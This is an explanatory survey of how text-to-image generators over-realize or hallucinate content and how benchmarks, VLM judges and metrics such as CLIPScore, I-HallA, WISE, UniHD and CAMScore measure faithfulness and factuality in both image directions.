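To check an automatic judge, two people independently labelled each of 2,841 generated images. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.68, and on 588 images they had no label in common. One of these images shows a woman wondering what her cat is doing, with a framed photograph of a cat on the counter. One annotator thought the photograph was a fitting way to show an absent cat, and the other thought the cat shouldn't have appeared.

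The judge, Claude Opus 5, answers a series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the target is visible. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.70 on whether a picture over-realizes its target, close to the 0.75 between the two human labelers. The judge agreed less with the human labels on hidden objects and text, with a kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.79 between the labelers, so those rates are less certain.

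A target may also appear for reasons unrelated to its mention, as a plane might in a picture of an airport. To check for this, Huang and colleagues replaced each target in the prompt with a blank and generated new pictures. The target still appeared in at most 9% of them for any system and situation, so coincidence explains little of the results. Because this control works by removing a word from the prompt, it can't test an object that the prompt never mentions, such as the bench.

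### How often do generators over-realize?

The table shows the percentage of pictures with over-realization. The last column covers only disruptive cases and is calculated from the published rates, weighted by the number of prompts in each situation.

| Generator | Negation | Mental state | Figurative | Hidden | All | All, disruptive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideogram v3 | 8 | 53 | 32 | 83 | 41 | 25 |
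| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2 | 61 | 51 | 69 | 43 | 26 |
| Nano Banana | 12 | 56 | 41 | 95 | 49 | 33 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43 | 73 | 39 | 75 | 53 | 35 |
| SD3.5-Medium | 34 | 87 | 40 | 78 | 54 | 38 |
| OmniGen2 | 51 | 86 | 45 | 81 | 61 | 45 |
| SD3.5-Large | 64 | 84 | 61 | 76 | 68 | 47 |
| Qwen-Image | 64 | 89 | 62 | 89 | 73 | 53 |

All eight systems over-realized on between 41% and 73% of pictures. The three commercial systems (the top three rows) handled simple negation well but had no clear advantage on hidden objects. Figurative targets mostly appeared without making the picture inconsistent, while hidden objects usually did make it inconsistent. For example, a letter might face the camera instead of the person reading it.

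These rates are much higher than a user would normally encounter. Huang and colleagues built the negation prompts from templates, but annotators wrote the other 498 by hand and kept a prompt only if Gemini over-realized the target in at least one of three pictures. This selection may particularly inflate the rates for Nano Banana, which is a Gemini model. It had the highest rate of the eight models on hidden objects, but only the sixth-highest on prompts from real users.

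For that comparison, they searched 10,000 random user prompts and found 202 whose wording fitted one of the four situations. They then added more prompts of the rare types, for a total of 397. Averaged over the eight systems, the over-realization rates were 60% for negation, 51% for mental states, 28% for figurative comparisons and 80% for hidden objects. A human check of a sample suggested that the judge's rates were 2 to 12 points too high. Real users' negations were harder than those in the templates because they often removed part of the subject, as in "no nose".

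These rates imply that such over-realization affects fewer than 1% of pictures for the 202 prompts from the random sample. The true share could be higher because the search relied on cue words, and a generator can show a page or screen facing the camera whenever a prompt describes someone reading.

A generator could also get an over-realization rate of 0% by ignoring every belief and comparison, because leaving out the target always counts as correct. Captioners can similarly avoid hallucinations by writing very little. Ideogram had the lowest rate on mental-state prompts, but it showed the imagined thing in an acceptable form in only 3% of pictures, compared with 28% for GPT-Image-1.5 and 37% for Nano Banana. Someone who asked for a woman imagining her friend might prefer a picture that shows what she is imagining.

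### Do the usual scores reward over-realization?

Huang and colleagues conclude that conventional metrics give higher scores to over-realized pictures. Their best evidence comes from pairs of pictures that the same open generator made from the same prompt, only one of which over-realized the target. The table shows how often each metric scored the over-realized picture higher. For a useful metric, this should happen in well under 50% of pairs. PickScore and HPSv2 are models trained to predict which pictures people prefer.

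| Metric | All pairs | Disruptive | Silent | Negation | Mental state | Figurative | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 64 | 69 | 44 | 75 | 56 | 60 | 38 |
| PickScore | 66 | 72 | 44 | 72 | 67 | 60 | 50 |
| HPSv2 | 65 | 69 | 50 | 65 | 72 | 70 | 38 |
| VQAScore | 33 | 25 | 80 | 5 | 67 | 75 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 as judge | 12 | 6 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 33 | 17 |

The conclusion that metrics reward over-realization holds for CLIPScore and the two preference models, but mainly because of disruptive cases. On silent cases, their choices are close to chance. VQAScore preferred the correct picture in two thirds of all pairs and in 95% of the negation pairs, so it doesn't reward over-realization in general. It does reward it for mental states and figurative comparisons, where the prompt contains no explicit "no". The margins of error are about 10 points for all pairs and would be wider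 for individual situations.

Claude Opus 5 looks like the best metric by far, but the same model also labelled which picture in each pair was over-realized. It may well have repeated any labelling mistakes when scoring, so its 12% is probably too favourable. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate the pictures and found a correlation of 0.78 between the two models' ratings, but they don't report how GPT-5.2 did on the pairs.

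### Does rewriting the prompt help?

Commercial systems rewrite prompts before drawing, which might explain their lower rates. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave five open generators prompts rewritten by Qwen-Image's official rewriter and by Ideogram's. Excluding hidden objects, Ideogram's rewriter removed 58% of the over-realizations and Qwen's removed 21%. Neither helped much with hidden objects, and Qwen's made those results worse for all five generators because it often described the hidden object as visible.

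The difference depended mostly on whether the rewritten prompt still named the target. The share of pictures that over-realized the target was 2% when the rewritten prompt dropped it, 38% when it was explicitly described as absent, 60% when it was merely mentioned, and 84% when it was described as visible. For a negated object, Ideogram's rewriter nearly always dropped the word, while Qwen's nearly always added a statement such as "no keyboard is present". With Qwen's rewriter, Qwen-Image's over-realization rate on negation rose from 64% to 81%.

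A user could also forbid the target directly. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the mental-state prompts saying that the target shouldn't appear, GPT-Image-1.5 showed it in 14% of pictures instead of 89%, but the open generators showed it about as often as before (85% and 86%). On figurative prompts, the added sentence made the open generators show the target more often, in 66% of pictures instead of 54%. A user would also have to know in advance which word the generator would take literally.

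### Why does mentioning a thing make it appear?

The text encoder might lose the difference between a tiger in a comparison and a tiger in the scene, or the generator might fail to use it. For each prompt, Huang and colleagues wrote a control that does ask for the target, such as "His vest is green, and he holds a cucumber". They trained a simple classifier to tell the two versions apart from the encoder's vector for the target word. It was right 81% to 100% of the time on the first three situations, so the encoder had kept the difference. On hidden objects it was right only 53% to 62% of the time, little better than guessing.

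In three open generators, the target word received 83% to 90% as much attention from the picture as it did in the control, while cue words such as "no", "imagines" and "like" received only 60% to 76% as much as an ordinary word. Over-realization was more common when the target received more attention. In FLUX.1-dev, the rate rose from 44% at the lowest attention levels to 77% at the highest.

This is weaker evidence of a cause than the Attend-and-Excite experiment, which changed the attention and observed the effect. Here the attention may partly result from the drawing, because the part of a picture that is becoming a cucumber would likely attend to the word "cucumber".

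### Can a rubric penalise things nobody mentioned?

OverReal checks each picture for an object named in advance, but a more general check has to detect objects that nobody named. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, do this by writing a new rubric for every generated picture. They used the 48 most complex prompts from a collection of about 7,000 described photographs.

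GPT-5.4-Pro sees the prompt and the picture and writes two sets of criteria. The positive ones cover what the prompt requires. The negative ones cover faults that the generator may have introduced, such as invented objects, distorted bodies, duplicated subjects and illegible text. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compares the picture with the prompt and the original photograph, and decides which criteria apply. Each criterion has a weight of up to 10 points, and the score is

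100 × (points earned − penalties) / (points possible), with a minimum of 0

One prompt described a mailbox shaped like a car. FLUX.2's picture earned 44 of 54 possible points but lost 17 for impossible geometry, garbled text and extraneous objects, leaving 27, or a score of 50%. The extraneous objects accounted for 5 of the lost points, and without that penalty the score would have been 59%.

Across the 48 prompts, the scorer found invented content 9 times for Gemini 3 Pro Image, 12 times for Ideogram 3.0 and 15 times for Hunyuan 3.0. For FLUX.2, it found invented content at most 7 times, because this wasn't among the three most common penalties and the third occurred 7 times. Garbled text and distorted shapes were more common than invented content for all four generators.

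Showing the picture to the rubric's writer lets it know what to ask about, but makes the penalties less consistent. The writer may include a criterion for invented objects in one picture's rubric and omit it from another's, and it chooses the weight each time. It normally writes one criterion per type of fault, so one stray sign can lower a picture's score as much as ten stray objects. Abdoli and colleagues haven't compared the verdicts with human judgments, so the counts are a rough guide.

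### How can a habitual style be detected?

Some additions are impossible to judge from one picture. Sunset light suits a picture of four monkeys, but it is a problem if the generator adds it to everything. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* measures such habits with the same four questions about every picture, whatever the prompt: whether it has warm sunset light, cold overcast light, a plain background or the look of a vintage film photograph. The VLM InternVL3.5-38B answers the questions, and the measure is its average probability of answering yes.

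Researchers tested whether generators learn to add content the prompt did not ask for when they are trained on a VLM's corrections. If a generator draws three monkeys instead of four, the VLM writes a better prompt for it to learn from. But the VLM also adds details, such as a mossy log, and the generator may learn to add those too. To make this effect easy to see, the researchers told the VLM to include a particular style in every rewritten prompt.

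In one test, the VLM favoured a vintage film look. An existing training method raised the share of vintage-looking images from the generator FLUX.2-klein from 3.8% to 94.2%, while the generator's geometric mean on GenEval 2 rose from 23.5 to 28.5. The researchers' method, Hindsight Twins, kept the vintage share at 2.7% but reached a geometric mean of 24.4. GenEval 2 scored the existing method higher, even though it made nearly every picture look like an old photograph, because none of the benchmark's questions concerned style.

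The probe compares a generator with an earlier version of itself, so it detects change but doesn't show whether the original habits were good. When the VLM had no instructions about style, one training method reduced the rate of plain backgrounds on SD3.5-M from 62.2% to 48.2%. The researchers count this as unwanted scenery. Hindsight Twins raised the rate to 76.2%, an equally large increase, and they describe this as preserving clean backgrounds. A user who wanted scenery might see the increase as a new habit.

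A fixed list of four questions can only find habits that someone thought to ask about. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) instead group more than 750,000 Midjourney pictures by how similar they look, then select the groups whose prompts have little in common. They call the pictures in these groups default images. For example, the prompt "pagpag", the Tagalog word for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, may produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. This method finds habits that affect the whole picture, but probably not small ones, such as a bench in every park.

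### What if users want the additions?

People often leave details out of prompts on purpose. *Position* (2026), a paper on natural and formal languages, describes how users of image generators start with short prompts, expecting the model to infer the rest, and add details if the picture isn't what they wanted. In *POET* (2025), a study of a tool that expands prompts automatically, some participants preferred pictures with unusual aspects they hadn't expected. A score that penalised every addition would therefore favour bare pictures over ones that users may prefer.

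The objection is weaker when a generator adds the same feature to every picture. Many participants in *POET* liked seeing differences between pictures, and a generator that uses the same lighting every time offers fewer of them. The objection also doesn't apply to content the user ruled out, such as a horse in a bathroom that the user said had no horse.

The objection that users may want the added content is strongest against some of OverReal's labels. If a prompt says that Tom is reading a letter and quotes the letter, the user may well want to read the words, even if the page has to face the wrong way. Huang and colleagues would accept a view over Tom's shoulder, but they count the turned page as disruptive. They treat silent over-realization only as a warning, partly because 33% of the second pictures generated from prompts that had produced a silent case were disruptive. For figurative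 prompts the figure was only 5%, so a tiger on an emblem in one picture is weak evidence that the next will show the coach with a tiger's head.

Researchers who train generators face the same choice, because a penalty for additions changes what the generator learns to draw. *RubricRL* (2025) includes a criterion for whether the background and accompanying objects suit the main ones, so chairs around a table would pass. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* judges additions by what the user probably intended. The table compares the rules.

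| Source | When an addition is a fault |
|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | Only when it contradicts a stated requirement |
| Qin and colleagues | Whenever the prompt doesn't mention the object, but as the mildest kind of error |
| Kasaei and Rohban | When a bias of the model put it there |
| Huang and colleagues | When the prompt mentions it but doesn't call for it to appear that way |
| Abdoli and colleagues | When an AI judge considers it extraneous, given the prompt and a reference photograph |
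| *RubricRL* | When it doesn't suit the main objects |
| *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* | When it breaks an explicit limit or conflicts with the user's likely intent |
| *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* | When a style becomes more common than it was before training |
| Simonen and colleagues | When unrelated prompts lead to nearly the same picture |

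For a single picture, a fair score could ignore neutral completions and count only the intrusive additions:

requested objects shown / (requested objects shown + intrusive additions)

Suppose the prompt asks for a dog, a ball and a cat, and the picture shows a dog, a ball, a bench, a tree and a person about to throw the ball. If only the person is intrusive, the adjusted score is 2/3. Ordinary precision is 2/5 because it also counts the bench and the tree as errors, so it favors images with blank backgrounds over images set in a park. Neither score reflects the missing cat, which needs a separate recall score.

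The formula is only as reliable as the decision about which additions are intrusive, and the raters in the study by Qin and colleagues didn't agree on that. The decision is easiest when the prompt sets a limit, such as "no people". When the prompt sets no limit, it would help to have several people label each addition and to publish how often they disagree.

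## What if the output contradicts the world and not the input?

Most of the checks described so far compare an image with a text. They can't detect an error that the image and the text share, or one about a fact that neither contains. Suppose a user asks for a map of Australia with the capital marked, and the generated map has a star on Sydney. The map marks a city as the capital and the prompt doesn't mention Canberra, so comparing the two reveals no error. Detecting the mistake requires a third source, such as an atlas.

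Faithfulness and factuality can come apart in both directions:

| | Image-to-text | Text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful but not factual | The caption correctly describes the glass pyramid outside the Louvre but says it is in Cairo | The prompt asks for a map with Sydney as Australia's capital, and the picture shows one |
| Factual but not faithful | An edited photograph shows a cat with five legs, and the caption says it has four | The prompt asks for a blue banana, and the picture shows a yellow one |

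The map would be a mistake in a geography worksheet but not in a novel set in an alternative Australia. A false picture also doesn't show that the generator lacks the relevant knowledge. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *False Claims, Credible Images* that some commercial generators correctly label a claim as false when asked about it but still draw it. VLMs can make the opposite mistake and answer with what is usually true instead of what the image shows, as GPT-5.4 often did on images that defied common sense.

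### Where does the reference for a caption come from?

For image-to-text, the third source is usually a label from someone who knows what the picture shows. The survey by Chen and colleagues separates common knowledge, such as the names of landmarks, from specialist knowledge. In one specialist example, a VLM describes the lungs in a COVID-19 patient's chest X-ray as healthy.

That answer is arguably unfaithful as well as factually wrong, because the image shows signs of disease. But most people couldn't see them, so a verifier without medical training needs a diagnosis to compare the answer with.

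Two benchmarks from 2024 supply such references. Med-HallMark grades medical errors by severity, from catastrophic ones, such as naming the wrong organ, to minor ones, such as naming the wrong type of scan. Ordinary precision would count each of these as one false claim. But severity is hard to assign by category. A report that puts a tumour in the wrong lung could do great harm, even though position may sound like a detail. HALLUCINOGEN includes questions about diseases in chest X-rays with known diagnoses. The diagnoses make the answers easier to mark but don't show how much harm each error would do.

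Medical image generation has fewer such tests. Chen and colleagues found that researchers mostly use general measures of image quality and similarity, such as CLIPScore, which are too coarse to detect specific medical errors. In their example, a generator produced an X-ray of an abdomen instead of a chest.

VLMs can also check facts in pictures without a label, but they miss many errors. In 2024, Lim and colleagues showed GPT-4o 200 correct pictures, mostly from textbooks, and 200 pictures by DALL-E 3 with factual errors. They asked it five times whether each picture was factual. For history, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer at least four times for 36 of the 100 incorrect pictures and 4 of the 100 correct ones. People had selected the incorrect pictures for their obvious errors, so GPT-4o would probably miss a larger share of subtle errors.

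Newer models do better when they receive specific questions and background knowledge. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check required details in 480 generated pictures. The model found 80% of the errors people had labelled, and 92% of the errors it reported were real. Its overall accuracy was 94.5%, but these figures imply that only about 21% of the details were wrong, so a judge that approved everything would have been right 79% of the time. People don't always agree on such details. Five annotators gave the same verdict on 83% of a sample of 288.

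### How can a textbook supply the questions?

Lim and colleagues based their text-to-image benchmark, I-HallA, on textbooks because editors have already checked the figures. They built and used it in four steps:

1. Annotators chose 100 prompts from science textbooks and 100 from history textbooks, mostly figure captions, each with a correct image.
2. GPT-4o compared each prompt with the correct image and with a flawed picture by DALL-E 3, and explained what was right or wrong. Ten people corrected the explanations.
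3. From these explanations, GPT-4o wrote five multiple-choice questions per prompt, with "None of the above" as the last option. People reviewed these too.
4. To test a generator, GPT-4o answers the questions by looking at the new picture.

The questions can therefore cover facts that aren't in the prompt. The score averages the share of correct answers over the set of prompts P:

I-HallA = (1/|P|) × Σₚ (correct answers for prompt p / 5)

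The table gives some of the original results, including a stricter score that requires all five answers to be right.

| Pictures | Science | History | All five right, science | All five right, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.309 | 0.533 | 0.030 | 0.117 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.398 | 0.579 | 0.077 | 0.110 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.661 | 0.666 | 0.227 | 0.133 |
| Correct images | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.517 | 0.533 |

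The last row shows how much the verifier limits the score. Even the correct images failed about one question in seven, and only about half passed all five. A generator with a strict score of 0.5 could therefore be as accurate as the correct images.

The history scores may also be too high for weak generators. Random guessing would give 0.2, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.533. GPT-4o can answer many history questions without a picture, so some of its correct answers may not have depended on what the generator drew. But annotators picked the picture with the most pronounced error for each prompt and generator, which probably made the generators look worse than they usually are.

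Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-4o's scores and those of 53 people, but the comparison used only ten images, four of them correct. Because the people answered the same questions as GPT-4o, the result suggests that GPT-4o reads the pictures much as people do, but it doesn't show that the questions cover every important fact.

The facts in I-HallA are now fairly easy for leading generators. *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025) tested GPT, Gemini and Qwen image models with and without retrieved information. Retrieval improved their scores on I-HallA, but less than on a harder benchmark, because the GPT and Gemini models had already learned most of the facts.

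### When does the verifier need a photograph?

Some factual prompts ask for one particular thing, such as Mont Saint-Michel or a keeshond, a breed of dog. It is hard to write questions that capture everything about how a keeshond looks, so Huang, He and colleagues (2024), in *T2I-FactualBench*, gave the verifier a reference photograph. They collected 1,600 specific concepts and wrote 3,000 prompts at three levels of difficulty:

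- a single concept, as in "an image of" followed by its name;
- a concept with an action, state or setting, such as a basset hound chasing a ball;
- several concepts in one picture, sometimes interacting.

GPT-4o compares each concept in the picture with its photograph and gives 0 or 1 for each of four features:

concept factuality = (shape + colour + texture + distinctive details) / 4

If a picture contains several concepts, the benchmark averages their scores. It separately scores whether the action or state is right and, at the third level, whether the whole picture fits together.

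On single concepts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 40.5 out of 100, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 46.2, and DALL-E 3, which wasn't tested on people, scored 55.5. At the third level, the two better generators had higher concept scores, at 68.9 and 71.3. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the language model that wrote the harder prompts favoured well-known concepts. The levels therefore differ in familiarity as well as complexity, so comparing them doesn't show how much harder it is to draw several things at once.

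To check that missing knowledge was the problem, the researchers replaced specific concepts in 100 third-level prompts with general ones, such as "basset hound dog" with "dog". FLUX.1-dev's concept score rose from 55.3 to 84.3. Missing knowledge probably explains much of the gap, but a "dog" is also easier to draw correctly because almost any breed will do.

GPT-4o was a more reliable verifier when given the photograph. Its concept scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.57 with the photograph and 0.44 without it. TIFA, whose questions are based on the prompt, had a correlation of 0.35.

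### Can a generator work out what the prompt means?

A prompt can also imply a fact without naming the thing to draw. In *WISE* (2025), a request for a common Mother's Day plant should produce carnations. The benchmark has 1,000 such prompts in 25 areas, with 400 on culture, 300 on time and space, and 300 on biology, physics and chemistry. GPT-4o sees the prompt, an explanation of what it requires, and the picture. It gives 0, 1 or 2 for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, which combine into a score from 0 to 1:

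WiScore = (0.7 × consistency + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × aesthetic quality) / 2

A beautiful and realistic picture of the wrong flower gets 0.3, so the score isn't the share of facts that are right. The exact weights matter little for comparing generators, since two other sets of weights produced almost the same ranking.

In the original results, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.50 and Qwen-Image scored 0.62. BAGEL scored 0.52 when it generated the image directly and 0.70 when it generated written reasoning first.

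The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to name their targets, to separate working out the answer from drawing it. Qwen-Image's score rose to 0.88, which means much of its difficulty was in working out what to draw. But averaged over the generators, 60% of the difficult prompts stayed difficult after rewriting, including 43% of those on culture and 85% of those on physics. Generators can usually draw a carnation when the prompt names it, but naming a physical process doesn't ensure that its effects will look right. In a chemistry example, the zinc coating on galvanised steel should first develop white corrosion, but generators often drew red rust.

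It isn't always clear whether a prompt asks for an image that follows real-world facts. *WISE* counts a candle that burns normally in outer space as an error because there is no oxygen there. But a user who asks for a candle in space may want a surreal picture, in which case an unlit candle would disappoint them.

Scores on the original version have since risen. In their ByteDance paper, Chen and colleagues list 0.80 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.89 for Qwen-Image with their prompt expansion system. *RS-Gen* (Bian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results on WISE Verified, an official update to the benchmark, with a Qwen model as the judge.

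| System | Original WISE | WISE Verified |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.52 | 0.352 |
| BAGEL with written reasoning | 0.70 | 0.628 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.62 | 0.510 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| Nano Banana Pro | – | 0.876 |

The columns aren't directly comparable because both the judge and the benchmark version changed. Changing the judge alone can shift a score considerably. On the original prompts, Qwen-Image scored 0.62, 0.57 or 0.50 depending on which of three VLMs graded its images, although the ranking of generators stayed almost the same.

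### What changes when a generator can reason or search first?

An image generator's training data can't include a car that came out last week. RS-Gen, which works with existing generators, looks up such information before drawing. One language-model agent clarifies the request, and a second lists the questions to answer. A third searches the web or calls a separate reasoning model, then adds the answers and any reference images to the instructions. The last agent has the generator draw the picture, checks it and tries again if necessary.

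With Qwen-Image as the generator, the first two agents raised the score on WISE Verified from 0.510 to 0.585. Adding reasoning and search raised it to 0.794, and checking the picture raised it to 0.823. Bian and colleagues added reasoning and search together, so their separate contributions are unknown. BAGEL's score rose from 0.352 to 0.628 with written reasoning and no search, which suggests that reasoning alone can help a lot with well-established facts. Search should matter more for rare or new things.

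Words may not fully convey how something looks. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) reports that Nano Banana Pro still got fine details of real things wrong because it couldn't search for images, and that reference pictures from a search agent helped. Qwen-Image sometimes drew the wrong details even when the search had found the right ones, for example in a scene with several characters.

A reference picture can also make a generator less faithful to the rest of the prompt. In *T2I-FactualBench*, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that accepts photographs scored 84.8 for factuality on single concepts, compared with 45.8 for the ordinary version. But at the second level, its success with requested actions, states and settings, such as a dog chasing a ball, fell from 65.8 to 50.8. The gain in factuality may be somewhat inflated, because the judge also compares the result with a photograph and could reward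 copying. Written descriptions raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's score for single concepts only from 46.2 to 49.7.

Search also adds a source of error. If it finds a photograph of the wrong car, the generator may reproduce that car accurately, and a verifier given only the retrieved photograph and the final picture would miss the mistake. RS-Gen tries to avoid retrieving the wrong car by searching for the exact name of the car model before looking for images.

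### Why are labelled pictures so hard to check?

In a diagram, map or chart, every label is a separate factual claim. A drawing of a cell with twelve labels can fail because of one misspelled word or one line that points to the wrong part. If each label had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, only 54% of such drawings would be free of errors.

Current generators are much less reliable than that. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tests science illustrations and scores text separately from the rest of the picture. GPT Image 2 scored 0.81 for following instructions about visual elements but 0.39 for following those about text. For the precision of what it showed, it scored 0.77 on visual elements and 0.48 on text. Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro had the most precise text of the nine generators listed, at 0.57, but scored only 0.23 for following instructions about text. Like a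 short caption, an image can score well on precision and still leave a lot out.

*KnowVis* handles this by separating required from optional facts. Its main test has 1,622 prompts about 240 specific points of knowledge, and a picture passes only if it gets every required detail right:

S = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, where each r is 1 for a correct detail and 0 for an incorrect one

A second set of 550 prompts, which are more open-ended, also has optional details, such as additional labels that would make a diagram more informative. Missing and incorrect optional details both score 0. This is a reasonable way to measure how much correct knowledge a picture contains, but not how misleading it is, because a false label is worse for a student than no label. The lists of questions may also miss a false label that the generator added on its own.

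Generators' scores depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Hu and colleagues cite a strict score of 74.6% for GPT-Image-2 on GenExam, which covers academic subjects such as biology, history and music. On the world-knowledge prompts in their own *GenOlympiad*, which they chose for difficulty, the same generator scored 5.4%. GPT-6 Astra, which draws by writing a program and had internet access, scored 27.5% on world knowledge and 45.5% on symbolic pictures, well above every image generator tested. A program can place exact text at exact positions, which probably helps with labels, but it can't correct the model's factual errors.

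### What evidence does each direction require?

A caption states its claims in words, so a verifier can look them up. The checking method UniHD, for example, includes a web search. But a search can confirm that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without showing that the photograph was taken there. Las Vegas has a half-size replica, and a close-up might not reveal which tower is in the picture. The photographer or the file's location data could settle the question.

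A generated picture of the Eiffel Tower wasn't taken at a real place, so the verifier has to judge whether it looks enough like the real tower. This requires reference photographs and a decision about which differences are errors, such as an extra platform, and which are irrelevant, such as a different sky. Many features are also harder to look up than a name, since few written sources say how many arches a building has or what colour a chemical turns halfway through a reaction.

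| | Image-to-text | Text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| Where the factual claims are | In the sentences the model wrote | In the appearance of things, and in any labels |
| What the third source must establish | What this particular image shows, and whether the statements about it are true | How a correct picture would look |
| Useful references | Location records, diagnoses, expert labels, encyclopedias | Photographs, textbook figures, scientific rules, maps |
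| Typical obstacle | Different things can look the same | The same thing can correctly look many different ways |

Facts that change over time are hard to check in both image-to-text and text-to-image generation, because the reference needs a date. Some prompts in *GenOlympiad* concern real-time information such as the current air quality, so a picture that was correct in the morning could be wrong by the evening. A caption that names a country's president has the same problem, unless the verifier has the photograph's date.

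## Can one method check both directions, and how reliable is it?

A program that compares a text with an image doesn't need information about which came first, so it could in principle check both captions and generated pictures. Researchers would then have one tool to test and improve instead of two, and "the clock is oval" would have to meet the same standard whether it was a model's claim or a user's request. But any type of error the program couldn't detect would be missed in both directions.

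### How does UniHD check a claim?

UniHD, the 2024 method by Chen and colleagues that uses one procedure for both directions, works in four steps:

1. It extracts claims from the response if the model wrote text, or from the prompt if the model drew a picture.
2. A VLM (GPT-4V or Gemini) writes questions that determine which tools each claim needs. For a claim about the colour of an athlete's uniform, it asks what colour the uniform is and tells an object detector to look for athletes and uniforms.
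3. The tools run in parallel. Grounding DINO locates objects by name, MAERec reads text in the image, and a Google search looks up facts. Colours, positions and actions have no tool of their own, so the VLM answers those questions itself.
4. The VLM receives the image, all the claims and the evidence. It labels each claim as hallucinatory or not and explains why.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MHaluBench, which has 200 captions and 200 answers by three open VLMs, and 220 pictures by DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. People labelled every claim. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinatory claims and sound claims.

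| VLM and method | Image-to-text | Text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, unaided | 74.97 | 75.45 |
| GPT-4V, shown two worked examples | 79.08 | 80.67 |
| GPT-4V with UniHD | 81.63 | 85.82 |
| Gemini, unaided | 62.28 | 52.99 |
| Gemini, shown two worked examples | 74.74 | 71.58 |
| Gemini with UniHD | 77.39 | 75.38 |

UniHD did best with both VLMs, but with GPT-4V, two worked examples and no tools produced more than half of UniHD's image-to-text gain and half of its text-to-image gain. A better prompt might therefore give much of the same improvement without the tools. The tools helped most with written text and facts, and barely helped with attributes, where the VLM was checking its own answers.

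Chen and colleagues conclude that errors are easier to detect in generated pictures than in written responses, perhaps because prompts are more regular than the text VLMs write. GPT-4V's scores fit this, but Gemini did worse on pictures with all three methods, so the result seems to depend on which model is the judge.

UniHD failed either because a tool supplied wrong evidence or because GPT-4V kept its initial answer despite correct evidence. The tests used claims prepared in advance, so the scores exclude any errors UniHD would make when extracting claims itself.

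### What does a list of claims leave out?

UniHD can find additions in captions, but it can't find them in generated pictures, and neither can TIFA or DSG. If a prompt asks for a dog, a ball and a cat, the object detector looks only for those three things, so UniHD won't report a bench that was added to the picture.

*What You See is What You Read?* (Yarom et al., 2023) also treats the two directions as one problem. It compares a method that turns the text into questions with a model trained to judge the whole image-text pair. Both methods check whether the image supports the text, so a bench that appears in the image but not in the text wouldn't count as an error.

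The Cross-graph Siamese Network, which appears in the survey by Chen and colleagues, also lists what the picture shows. It builds one scene graph from the image and another from the text, and a neural network compares them. A language model then decides which differences are hallucinations. The image's graph would include the bench if the program building the graph detected it.

According to the survey, this method outperformed earlier ones on MHaluBench. The benchmark's text-to-image labels cover only claims from the prompts, so this result doesn't show that the method handles additions.

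### Can translating a caption back into a picture reveal its errors?

A round-trip check avoids claims altogether. An image generator draws a picture from the caption, and a program compares the new picture with the original. If F is the VLM that writes the caption, G is the generator and x is the original image, the score is

R = similarity(x, G(F(x)))

This method compares one image with another and needs neither labels nor human captions.

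*Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (Cui, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity between the two images in three ways. It compares them pixel by pixel, compares vectors that represent their overall content, and pairs up their objects to compare the appearance, position and depth of each pair. A small neural network, trained on human ratings, combines the results into a score called CAMScore.

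On one set of captions, CAMScore had a Kendall correlation of 0.575 with people's ratings, compared with 0.538 for CLIPScore and 0.561 for the best earlier method. (Kendall's correlation is based on how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order.) The improvement is small, and some of it may be because CAMScore, unlike CLIPScore, was trained on human ratings.

CAMScore's object matching also seems poorly suited to detecting hallucination. It penalizes the new picture for having fewer objects than the original, but not for having more. If a caption mentions a bench that isn't in the original picture and the generator draws it, only the other parts of the score can reflect the error.

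A faithful caption can fail a round-trip check for several reasons:

- It leaves details open. "A dog on a beach" is true of countless photographs, so the generator will almost certainly draw a different dog on a different beach. Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026), in *CycleCap*, describe the relation between images and texts as many-to-many for this reason.
- The generator makes its own mistakes. In XTC-Bench, software found 89% of the requested objects in pictures by GPT-Image-1.5. If every object had that chance of appearing, independently of the others, only 31% of perfect ten-object captions would get all ten objects back (0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.31).
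- The result depends on chance, because the generator draws a different picture each time it starts from different noise.

An unfaithful caption can also pass. If it mentions a knife that isn't in the photograph and the generator leaves the knife out, the two pictures will match. The generator's defaults also affect the score. "A wedding cake" is an equally accurate caption for a white cake and a green one, but it will score higher for the white one if the generator usually makes wedding cakes white.

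These problems matter less when the score only has to rank captions of the same photograph. Krestenitis and colleagues used the score this way to train VLMs on about 83,000 photographs. The VLM wrote eight captions for each photograph, and Stable Diffusion 3 drew a picture from each caption, starting from the same noise each time. Training then made the VLM more likely to write captions like those whose pictures most resembled the photograph.

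Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved the most. After training, its captions covered 76.9% of the objects in one benchmark, up from 72.3%. Its score on MMHal, where 6 means an accurate answer and 0 a fully hallucinated one, rose from 3.78 to 4.09. The other three VLMs gained 0.07 to 0.17 points. MMHal has only 96 images, so the evidence that captions became more complete is stronger than the evidence that hallucination fell.

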